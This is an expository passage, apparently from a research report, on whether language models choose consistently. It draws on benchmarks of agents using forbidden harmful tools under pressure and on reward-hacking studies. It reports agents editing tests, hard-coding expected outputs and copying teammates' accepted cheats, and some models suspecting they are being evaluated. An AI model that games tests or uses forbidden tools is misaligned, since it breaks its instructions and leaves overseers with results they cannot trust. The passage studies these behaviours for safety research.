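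*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) changed a tool's name in a high-stakes setting. It tested whether models would use simulated dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers an AI system copying itself or gathering resources. In each of 979 scenarios, the agent is given a task and two tools, and is told that either tool will complete the task. One tool is safe, while the agent's instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do.

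The safe tool never works. Each correct call returns an error and a statement that the system behind the tool is at fault, not the agent's request. The agent receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, and it has up to 12 turns before the first message and after each one. The run ends early if it uses the harmful tool. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of greater power, and assurances that oversight is weak. Running every scenario with each kind gives 5,874 tasks.

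The *PropensityScore* is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at least once, averaged over the four areas:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d} \frac{m_d}{n_d},$$

where $n_d$ is the number of scenarios in area $d$ and $m_d$ is the number in which the agent used the harmful tool. Sehwag and colleagues measured it with a name that made the harm obvious, and again with a harmless-sounding name for the same tool. The tool's function and the explicit warnings about it stayed the same. The table gives the results for six of the 12 models.

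| Model | No pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, harmful name | Full pressure, benign name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |

The new name raised o4-mini's score by 43.5 percentage points without giving it any new option. Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", meaning that the models react to alarming words more than to the consequences of an action. Ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain this, because the models answered "no" over 99% of the time when asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools. They may still have doubted that a tool with such a mild name could do the damage described.

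The effect of pressure is harder to interpret as a test of preferences, and Sehwag and colleagues do not present it as one. The two tools are nominally equivalent, but the safe one always fails, so the agent must choose between finishing the task by forbidden means and leaving it unfinished. The messages then change the expected results of each choice. An agent told that its company will go bankrupt has more to lose by leaving the task unfinished, and one told that nobody checks its actions may expect a lower chance of punishment. The senders also become more senior, from automated notices up to executives, so the agent could take a message as permission. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes might therefore use the harmful tool only under pressure. The comparison of names is easier to interpret because only the name differs.

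A tool that always fails may also look staged. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) studies agents' tendency to take steps that would help with many different goals, such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown. It reports a search of 1,680 runs for signs that a model thought it was being evaluated. Most of the matches were ordinary uses of words like "evaluator" within the task. The clear cases were concentrated in runs where Gemini Pro found a path blocked. Disabling an action may therefore lead some models to suspect a test, though the search could not detect suspicions that a model kept out of its visible text.

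### A change in behavior without a new tool

If signs of approval can change what an agent does, they should do so even when its tools stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Every agent had the same five tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running the tests, and submitting its work.

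Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which labeled code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In teams of the model gpt-5.6-luna, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

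Vaid considers two explanations. The record may have acted as permission, or it may have shown the agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. In the second case, the record would have worked like a hint by making a result easier to reach.

There is evidence for both. Among agents working alone, a working cheat with no author or label raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, which permission from a teammate can't explain. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents also cheated with no code to copy. When agents working alone were told only that submissions passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

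Changing the label while keeping the code the same gives the best evidence that more than method was involved. The share of agents who copied an accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. But permission isn't the only possible explanation. An agent that always cared more about having its work accepted than about the rules would cheat when it expected acceptance, and cheat less when it learned that cheats might be penalized. The label would have changed its beliefs about the consequences without changing how it ranked them.

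Vaid also looked for a representation of permission inside the open model Llama-3.1-8B. A detector trained on the model's internal activity gave a score of 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when it had been told that cheating was allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61), and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the change in behavior.

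An earlier signal can affect later choices. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat in the record for a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An experimenter who changes tools in the middle of a conversation therefore risks measuring the effects of what came before.

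### Ranking outcomes in more detail

A defender of the test can reply that the experimenter described the outcomes too crudely. If an agent cares about how it finishes a task as well as whether it finishes, it may have one stable ranking of more detailed outcomes.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying home, because turning down the mountaineering trip to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular if staying home counts as a single outcome, but not if staying home as a coward and staying home without being one count as different outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying home without being a coward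 first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying home as a coward.

The same move works for agents. An agent in PropensityBench might rank finishing the task by permitted means first, leaving it unfinished second, and finishing it by forbidden means last. That agent would never use the harmful tool, whatever its name. One of Vaid's agents might rank passing the tests with a cheat its team accepts above failing honestly, and failing honestly above passing with a cheat its team hasn't accepted. Seeing its team accept a teammate's cheat could then change what the agent does without changing this ranking. The agent would be consistent, but its cheating would still break its instructions.

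The reply is also reasonable for the agent that violated WARP when the experimenter swapped its debugger for the drafting tool. Suppose the agent considers a drafted page, which someone has to check for errors, worse than a page it writes itself. With the drafting tool, it would have needed $2 \times 2 + 5 \times 2 = 14$ hours to repeat its earlier choice of fixing 2 bugs and writing 5 pages itself, but it had only 12. With the debugger, it couldn't have produced drafted pages. Neither combination was feasible in the other situation, so the agent passes the WARP test.

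### When redescription makes the test empty

Filipović shows where this can lead with the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He has odd feelings about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are no longer circular. Anyone's circular preferences can be redescribed in the same way. Broome worries that a requirement not to have circular preferences would then require nothing, because no one could violate it. Mamou calls this the "emptiness problem".

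Suppose an agent chooses from menus, and we describe choosing $x$ from menu $S$ as the outcome $(x, S)$, so that an outcome includes everything else that was on offer. No outcome then appears on two menus, so the agent can't choose one outcome over another on one menu and do the reverse on a different one. Longer cycles are also impossible, because each choice shows only that the chosen outcome beats the others on its own menu. Those others were never chosen, so every chain of preferences stops after one step. A utility function that gives 1 to each chosen outcome and 0 to every other therefore explains any behavior, including picking at random.

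Even modest redescription weakens the test. Of the 49 possible pairs of choices with the debugger and the drafting tool, 8 violate WARP. Suppose the agent always uses the drafting tool for its pages when the tool is available. If drafted pages count as different from pages written without the tool, the only pair that still fails is the one where the agent writes 6 pages with the debugger available and fixes 6 bugs with the drafting tool available. An agent choosing at random would then pass about 98% of the time, up from 84%. If bugs fixed with the debugger also count as different from bugs fixed without it, the last violation becomes a tie that indifference can explain, and every pair passes GARP.

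Leaving the descriptions entirely to the agent doesn't solve the problem. Mamou argues that decision theory already assumes that the description includes everything the agent finds relevant, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović objects that Herb does find the pairing relevant, so he would pass. With an AI agent, it is also difficult to find out what the agent considers relevant. If the experimenter infers this from the agent's choices, any reversal can be taken as evidence that the agent draws a new distinction.

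Broome's own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might count, but Herb's feelings about pairings presumably wouldn't. Filipović argues that many cases are unclear. For example, Maurice might feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a trip to the mountains, but it's unclear whether that feeling is a good enough reason to count staying home after refusing the trip as a separate outcome. We can't settle this without first deciding which feelings a rational person may act on, and consistency alone can't tell us that.

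The philosopher James Dreier proposes a test that doesn't rule out any preference in advance. If Maurice's detailed ranking is real, he should prefer staying home, without being a coward, to going mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying home cowardly, but he can imagine it. Mamou objects that someone might have a good reason for a circular pattern without holding the imagined preference Dreier's test requires, or might hold that preference for an unrelated reason. Filipović adds that Herb could report whatever imagined preferences he needs.

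Dreier's idea may work better for agents than for Maurice, because an experimenter can make some of the imagined choices real. For example, permission doesn't have to depend on which tools are available. If an agent seems to have used a new tool only because its presence implied permission, the experimenter can state the same rule about what is permitted with both sets of tools. If the agent believes the rule and its choices still conflict, a difference in permission doesn't explain the conflict. A distinction that refers to the menu, such as "a fixed bug when a scan was also available", can't be tested this way, because that outcome can't occur when no scan is available.

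Filipović prefers to keep outcomes coarse and accept that rationality doesn't always require transitivity, the rule against circles like Herb's. An experimenter who follows this advice would apply the axioms only where how the agent gets a result shouldn't matter. If a user cares only about how many tests pass and allows every available tool, then neither a tool's name nor its place in the list is a reason to accept fewer passing tests.

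Any richer description of the outcomes should therefore rest on a difference that the agent could have reason to care about, and the same outcome must be feasible with more than one set of tools. The experimenter should choose the description before seeing the data and calculate how often random choices would pass under it. An agent could reasonably care whether its user allowed an action. It has no such reason to care about the difference between the two names in PropensityBench, since both referred to the same tool and came with the same warnings. Drafted pages are a different outcome from other pages if they contain more errors, but if a reader can't tell them apart and the drafted pages need no extra checking, the case for separating them is much weaker.

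## Whether language models choose consistently when prices and menus vary

When the prompt states the prices, the experimenter doesn't have to measure a frontier, because the model needs only arithmetic to work out which options fit its budget. Skill and beliefs still matter, but less than for an agent that has to find and fix bugs. Several research teams have tested language models this way, using budgets of points, pairs of tasks and longer menus.

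### Dividing points between two goods

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a test that economists give to people. The model made 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same decisions to 347 Americans.

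Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version satisfied GARP exactly, which random choices almost never do. The model also bought less of a good when its relative price rose, and did so more reliably than people. Two changes to the presentation made both patterns much weaker. One reworded the prompt to give the number of points that one unit costs, instead of the number of units that one point buys. The other had the model pick from 11 listed combinations instead of naming its own. The table shows the average CCEI, where 1 means perfect consistency.

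| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases from its training text. Unfamiliar prices might have prompted a "50-50 split", and a list of options might have prompted "all or nothing". But a model that always spent half its points on each good would commit no violations and score 1, because that is the best choice for anyone maximizing the product of the two quantities. A model that always spent everything on the same good would also score 1. To score lower, GPT-3.5 must have switched between habits or misread some of the prices.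 Misreading is plausible, because after the rewording its purchases hardly responded to prices in the tests of risk and time. In the test with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests of risk and sharing on four later models. Normally the models made their 25 decisions one at a time in a single conversation. In one variant they received all 25 in one prompt, and in another they chose from 21 listed options. These are the average CCEI scores for the two risky assets.

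| Model | One decision at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

In the sharing test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in every format, while the two small models again did worse in both variants. So by 2025, larger models no longer showed the drop that listing options caused in GPT-3.5. It is less clear whether the drop from reworded prices also disappeared, because these tests didn't include that change.

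The models also had their earlier answers in context, both in the running conversation and in the single prompt. A model could score well by copying how it had divided its points before. Starting a new conversation for each decision would rule this out.

Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects GARP to be harder to satisfy with more of both. Researchers can easily ask a language model for hundreds of decisions about five or ten goods, which would be impractical with people.

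### Consistent within a role

Wang, Yao and colleagues also told the models to act as particular kinds of people, such as a man or a mathematician. None of these personas significantly changed the consistency of any model's choices, as measured by CCEI. But personas can change what a model prefers. In games about sharing money and taking risks, they significantly changed 35.7% of the average choices compared, and occupations changed 48.3%.

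Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) with a different result, in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP, so it is unsettled whether a model stays consistent within any role it is given. Even if a model is perfectly consistent within each role, an experimenter who mixes roles in one data set may find violations. Suppose the agent with the debugger acted as a technical writer and fixed 2 bugs and wrote 5 pages, while the agent with the drafting tool acted as a tester and fixed 5 bugs and wrote 2 pages. Together these choices violate WARP, but a writer who cares more about pages and a tester who cares more about bugs could each have a stable ordering. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch's role.

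### Putting prices on moral answers

Models look less consistent when the choices concern moral questions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 5, but in each of 161 rounds a linear constraint limited which combinations of answers they could give, much as a budget limits which goods a shopper can buy together.

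Some of the "prices" were negative, so a model could raise two answers at once. This is useful because the best answer to a moral question isn't always the highest. For example, a model whose ideal answers are 4 and 2 gains nothing by moving to 5 and 5.

Because models often make arithmetic mistakes, Seror gave them 100 randomly drawn combinations that met the constraint and asked them to pick one. None satisfied GARP exactly, but that is a harsh standard here because a model's favorite combination may not have been among the 100. Seror therefore compared each model's score with the scores of random choices from the same lists. Seven models scored better than 95% of the random data sets, and two of those scored better than 99%.

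Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed by luck, so the result is some evidence of consistent choice. The other 32 were not clearly distinguishable from random choice. The seven that passed included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so the result doesn't fit a simple pattern of larger models being more consistent.

The seven models also had similar preferences. Seror's estimates of the answers each would give without constraints were all close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. When Seror actually asked the questions without constraints, models' support for using personal data, restricting people's autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions tended to be lower than these estimates implied.

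### Cycles in choices between two tasks

Points in a hypothetical budget have no consequences for a model, but the 20 models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested had to begin the task they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions came in ten categories, nine of which used real questions from Quora. In another experiment, the models picked between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. The models didn't know that the experimenters would cut off this work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words).

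To measure cycles, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues took every set of three questions for which a model had made all three comparisons. Each model compared questions within 20 groups of ten, which gives 2,400 sets of three. The share of these sets that form cycles is the model's cycle probability. Models with higher general capability tended to have lower cycle probabilities on the Quora questions ($r = -0.67$, $p < 0.01$).

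A model can produce cycles even if it has a perfectly good ranking, because its choices may be noisy. Suppose it picks the option it ranks higher with probability $q$ in every pair. For three options ranked A, B, C, a cycle occurs if the model gets only the choice between A and C wrong, or gets only that choice right. The probability is

$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q).$$

The chance of a cycle is 25% for a model that picks at random, 9% if $q = 0.9$ and about 3% if $q = 0.97$. A model with fewer cycles may therefore have the same kind of ranking as other models but follow it more reliably. More capable models also had stronger preferences in the paper, measured by how far their estimated choice probabilities were from 50%, which fits this explanation.

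The order of the options also adds noise. When two professional tasks were equally attractive, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first were 257 to 1. Because the experimenters randomized the order, a model that always takes the first option produces cycles at the same 25% rate as one that chooses at random. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had much smaller position biases than models that don't.

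Excluding the models with strong position biases slightly weakened the trend for the Quora questions ($r = -0.60$, $p = 0.02$, 14 models) and left no significant trend for the professional tasks ($r = -0.25$, $p = 0.42$, 13 models). Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether a model's choices can be trusted, but the filtered figures are more informative about whether capable models have more settled views about tasks. They support that conclusion for one of the two sets of tasks.

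Choices between pairs can test for cycles, but they don't trace a frontier. They could show that an agent prefers fixing a bug to writing a page, but not how many pages it would give up to fix one more bug. The experiment that came closest to varying a price offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. At equal output lengths, models were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks like sorting than for creative ones like writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Output length works somewhat like a price here, although Wang, Lobanova and colleagues don't describe it as one. But each choice involved only one kind of task, so the model never had to trade one kind for another.

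### Menus of up to 18 products

A model whose choices between pairs contain no cycles can still reverse a preference when the menu grows. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested this with 18 Apple Watches. They used every possible menu of two or three watches and a 3% sample of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. They queried each model, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2,000 times per menu, or about 17.6 million times in all, and shuffled the order of the watches each time.

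Chang and colleagues tested only the weaker hypothesis that a model draws its ranking at random for each query. This hypothesis implies regularity, meaning that adding a watch to a menu can't make the model choose another watch more often. It also places further restrictions on larger collections of menus. They calculated how far each model's choice frequencies were from the nearest set of frequencies the hypothesis allows.

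| Model | Distance | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | below 0.001 |

Both models fail the test. DeepSeek V4 Flash comes closer to passing, and the difference between the two is significant at the 10% level. With so many queries, the test can detect small departures from consistency, and the distance adds up departures over thousands of menus. The distance is therefore more useful for comparing the models than for judging how often either one is inconsistent.

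A habit of picking the first watch could explain these failures if it grows stronger on longer menus, but not if it is constant. When the order is random, a constant habit amounts to picking at random, and the hypothesis allows random picks, either alone or in any fixed mixture with picks from a ranking. But suppose a model always takes the better of two watches and takes the first of 15 without comparing them. It never picks its least favorite watch from a pair, yet picks it from the long menu once in every 15 queries on average, which violates regularity. The violation would then come from reading long lists less carefully, and the model's ranking of watches might still be stable.

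Buchanan and Foster report a related weakness in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates how models weigh an investment portfolio's average return against its risk. The models responded to risk and return in largely coherent ways, but they often gave different weights to two identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed, which no ranking of portfolios by risk and return can explain.

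### Diagnoses and the costs behind them

A model with a stable preference ordering might also be able to describe it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

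Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Let $p$ be the model's probability, and let $c_{FP}$, $c_{FN}$ and $c_D$ be the costs of a false alarm, a missed condition and a deferral. The expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed condition and 0.6 for a deferral. If the probability of the condition is 30%, diagnosing it has an average penalty of 0.7 and ruling it out has one of 1.2, so deferring is best. At 50%, diagnosing is best, with an average penalty of 0.5, and at 10%, ruling out is best, with an average penalty of 0.4. Only the ratios of the penalties affect these decisions, so Yamin and colleagues estimated two ratios for each model in each medical setting. They also asked the models directly what ratios they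 would use. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of penalties explains.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

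The models' reports predicted their decisions poorly. The models often exaggerated how much worse a missed condition was than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the general task didn't consistently improve their reports.

The fitted costs did better, as expected, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero explains regardless of their other preferences. A high score in such a setting is therefore little evidence of how a model weighs one error against the other.

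Adding the model's own probability to the prompt made its decisions much easier to explain, but it also changed the penalties that explained them. The models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information. Alternatively, a model may take a stated probability as a sign that the user wants a verdict, much as people draw inferences from menus.

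The models were also told which costs to use. Their fitted costs usually moved toward the specified ones, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. The models therefore only partly controlled their trade-offs, even when told which ones to make.

### One ordering, or one for each framing

These results could mean that a language model has a single preference ordering, which guides its choices more reliably as the model becomes more capable, and that the remaining inconsistencies are mistakes. They could also mean that a model is consistent only within one framing or role, and that its ordering can change when the framing does.

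The decline in cycles on the Quora questions supports the first reading, as does GPT-4o's consistency when options were listed, a format in which GPT-3.5 had been inconsistent. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models satisfied the standard axioms for choices under risk considerably better when they used more reasoning. Longer reasoning plausibly reduces errors in arithmetic and reading, which would make an existing preference ordering easier to detect.

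All of that evidence concerns consistency within one format, but a model can be consistent in each of two formats and still prefer different things in them. Wang, Yao and colleagues found signs of this. Switching from open answers to listed options had almost no effect on the CCEI of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but in the games about sharing and risk, it significantly changed 55% of the average choices across the four models, and every model was affected. The medical decisions show a similar pattern more directly. Stating the probability made the choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning perfectly consistent with one set of costs, but a different set from before.

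The two readings are partly compatible, since greater capability could make a model more consistent within each framing without making the framings agree. To test whether the framings agree, an experimenter would have to pool the choices from several of them and calculate a single CCEI. Both Chen and colleagues and Wang, Yao and colleagues calculated a separate CCEI for each condition, so even a perfect score in every condition wouldn't rule out the second reading.

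*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the results from this line of work as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and recommends using the tests as diagnostics of a trained system. On this view, passing the tests does not show that a model has the kind of stable utility function economists use to judge whether someone is better off. This caution seems right for the budget tests, where rewording the prices lowered GPT-3.5's score in the sharing test from 0.997 to 0.698, even though the affordable combinations stayed the same.

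## What happens when agents gain a tool, receive a hint or lose an action

The budget tests changed only numbers in a prompt. Other experiments change what models can do or what help they get, for example by offering a way out of a conversation, revealing part of a solution or blocking access to files. Most of the researchers were studying cheating, flattery or model welfare, so the comparisons below with a single preference ordering are this report's unless otherwise noted.

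As with the debugger and the security scan, an agent with one preference ordering should change its choice only to choose a newly added action or to replace one it has lost. A hint should change the agent's choice only if it affects what the agent can achieve or what it believes about its options.

### A way to leave the conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave language models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a direct question that the experimenters inserted after the model's replies. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had three open models reply to every user message, and counted the conversations that each model chose to leave at least once. The models chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the data.

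These raw rates are probably too high. The models were continuing conversations that other models had started, which a separate test suggested could raise exit rates by up to four times. The direct question also produced false exits, in 22% of cases for the one model checked. For example, a model that had been translating for a user might treat the question as more text to translate. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate real exit rates of 0.06% to 7%.

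A model with a stable ranking of leaving and staying should make the same choice with each method, provided that the methods give the same result and take the same effort. Using the tool or the phrase takes more effort than answering the direct question, because the model has to remember an option described at the start of the conversation and act on it unprompted. The wording also differs, as only the question includes having "felt disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" as a reason to leave.

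Suppose the methods of leaving a conversation differ only in a fixed drawback, $c_m$ for method $m$, and a model leaves when what it would gain by leaving, $v$, is greater than $c_m$. Then a model that leaves a conversation by one method would also leave it by any method with a smaller drawback. Ensign and colleagues report that the prompts a model chose to leave varied substantially between methods, while rewording a method mostly changed only how often the model left. Moving the direct question into the model's standing instructions produced yet another pattern. A fixed drawback for each method can't easily explain this, although chance could account for some of the mismatch, and a method's drawback might be larger in some conversations than in others.

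They regard the question as unresolved, and they point out that human preferences also change with the wording of a question.

None of the methods let the model leave, which is a more basic problem. The model read in all three descriptions that its choice would "not actually affect the continuation of this specific interaction". A model that believed this could use the exit only to record a preference, which is closer to answering a survey than to choosing an outcome. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues avoided this problem by making models start the tasks they chose. The differences between methods are therefore weak evidence against a stable ordering, but they do show that an exit rate from a single method is a poor measure of how much a model wants to leave.

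A better test would look at what a model does when it could leave but stays. Regularity means that adding an exit can't make any other response more likely. Ensign and colleagues mention that regularity could fail if a model sees the exit tool in its instructions, assumes it is supposed to leave and steers the conversation to a natural close. They list the effect of an exit on unrelated behavior as an open question.

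### A way to stop and report

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes such a test has almost always broken these rules, so they used the pass rate as a measure of cheating. In one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated about half the time.

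At first, an agent couldn't easily stop, because the software kept it working for a fixed number of turns and returned a message after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then added a phrase that an agent could submit to flag the task for a human and end the run at once. The share of tasks on which GPT-5 and o3 cheated fell from roughly half to roughly a tenth. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

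A single preference ordering can explain all of this. If GPT-5 ranks flagging the task and stopping above cheating, and cheating above a long run of failures, it will cheat only when it can't flag the task. Claude Opus 4.1 may rank cheating higher than GPT-5 does, or it may not have recognized its solutions as cheating. In one case it defended code that contradicted the specification as necessary for compatibility with older versions.

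The new option also came with an instruction to use it when a task contained errors, and instructions alone can have large effects. GPT-5 cheated on most of a set of shorter problems when the instructions were loose and on almost none when they were strict, with the same actions available both times.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer, a written policy against cheating, both or neither. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, five times in each condition. A run counted as cheating if the agent wrote the expected answers into its code or edited the tests, even if its solution turned out to be correct.

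| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 24% | 15% |
| Policy | 10% | 5% |

Gomez estimates that the tool alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1 and the policy alone by a factor of 4.1. If the two worked independently, together they would cut the odds by a factor of about 8.8, close to the measured 9.2. With both in place, six of the eight models never cheated.

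Even without the tool, an agent could describe the fault in its submitted answer. Agents raised concerns about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned them in the final answer in only 12%. An agent with a stable preference ordering might behave this way if it valued a report to a reviewer more than a note that might go unread, or it might not have thought of a note as an option.

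The wording of the text introducing the tool is a third possible explanation, and Gomez acknowledges it as a limitation. That text also included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". In a further condition, agents received a short instruction against cheating but no tool or policy document, and they cheated in 17% of runs, almost as low as the 15% with the tool. Much of the tool's apparent effect could therefore come from the advice that accompanied it.

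Regularity implies that adding the tool can't make cheating more likely. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 11 of 45 runs without the tool or the policy and in 13 of 45 with the tool alone, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance. With the short instruction, it cheated in 22. Regularity doesn't apply to that result because the instruction added no action. The increase could also be chance, since a large difference is more likely to turn up among so many comparisons. Still, an experimenter can't assume that words meant to discourage cheating will work on every model.

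### More tools and longer menus

Having more tools shouldn't hurt an agent that wants correct answers and knows when a tool will help, because it can ignore the ones it doesn't need. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of whether models call tools when they need them, found that four of seven models made redundant calls and performed worse. These models may prefer using tools, or they may misjudge what they can do alone. The paper's framework therefore first assesses whether a model can solve a problem adequately without help.

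Extra tools can also make cheating easier. Zhong and colleagues compared a minimal setup with a fuller one that included a text editor and tools for running commands and code. On tasks from software projects, agents with the fuller setup solved more of the ordinary tasks and cheated on more of the impossible ones. An agent with a single preference ordering could do both, since the new tools make both honest work and cheating easier.

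On the shorter problems, most models cheated more with the fuller setup even when they solved fewer ordinary problems, so the increase is harder to attribute to greater ability. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers mostly train models in setups with tools, and that this makes the models more inclined to cheat in such setups. The fuller setup also allowed up to 25 turns on these problems instead of 10, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase.

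A small example with an older model shows how adding an option can reverse a choice. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, describes tests in which GPT-4o-mini chose among workplace actions. When it could put a job applicant on hold or arrange a phone interview, it chose the interview. When it could also reject the applicant, it chose to put the applicant on hold. This violates the contraction condition because removing the option to reject, which the model didn't choose, changes its choice.

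The documentation attributes such reversals to a "compromise effect", a tendency to pick the middle option. The model might instead have taken the option to reject as a sign that the employer was being selective. Still, 74% to 92% of its sets of choices, depending on the type of task, were consistent with a strict ranking of the five actions. Each set covered all ten pairs and five menus of three, so a model choosing at random would produce a consistent set about once in 2,000 attempts.

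### Hints that make an answer reachable

A hint can help a model work out an answer or suggest which answer someone expects. A partial solution mostly helps the model work out the answer. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution to each problem, reworded so that it never stated the final answer. In one version the model saw the beginning of the solution, and in another it saw the whole solution with some words hidden at random.

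Accuracy rose steadily as the hints hid fewer words of the solution. Hints that showed the solution from the beginning made little difference until they revealed most of it. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level. On grade-school math problems, models trained with less than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations got almost nothing right without a hint. With half the words visible, even models trained with about a thousandth of that amount scored above 7%.

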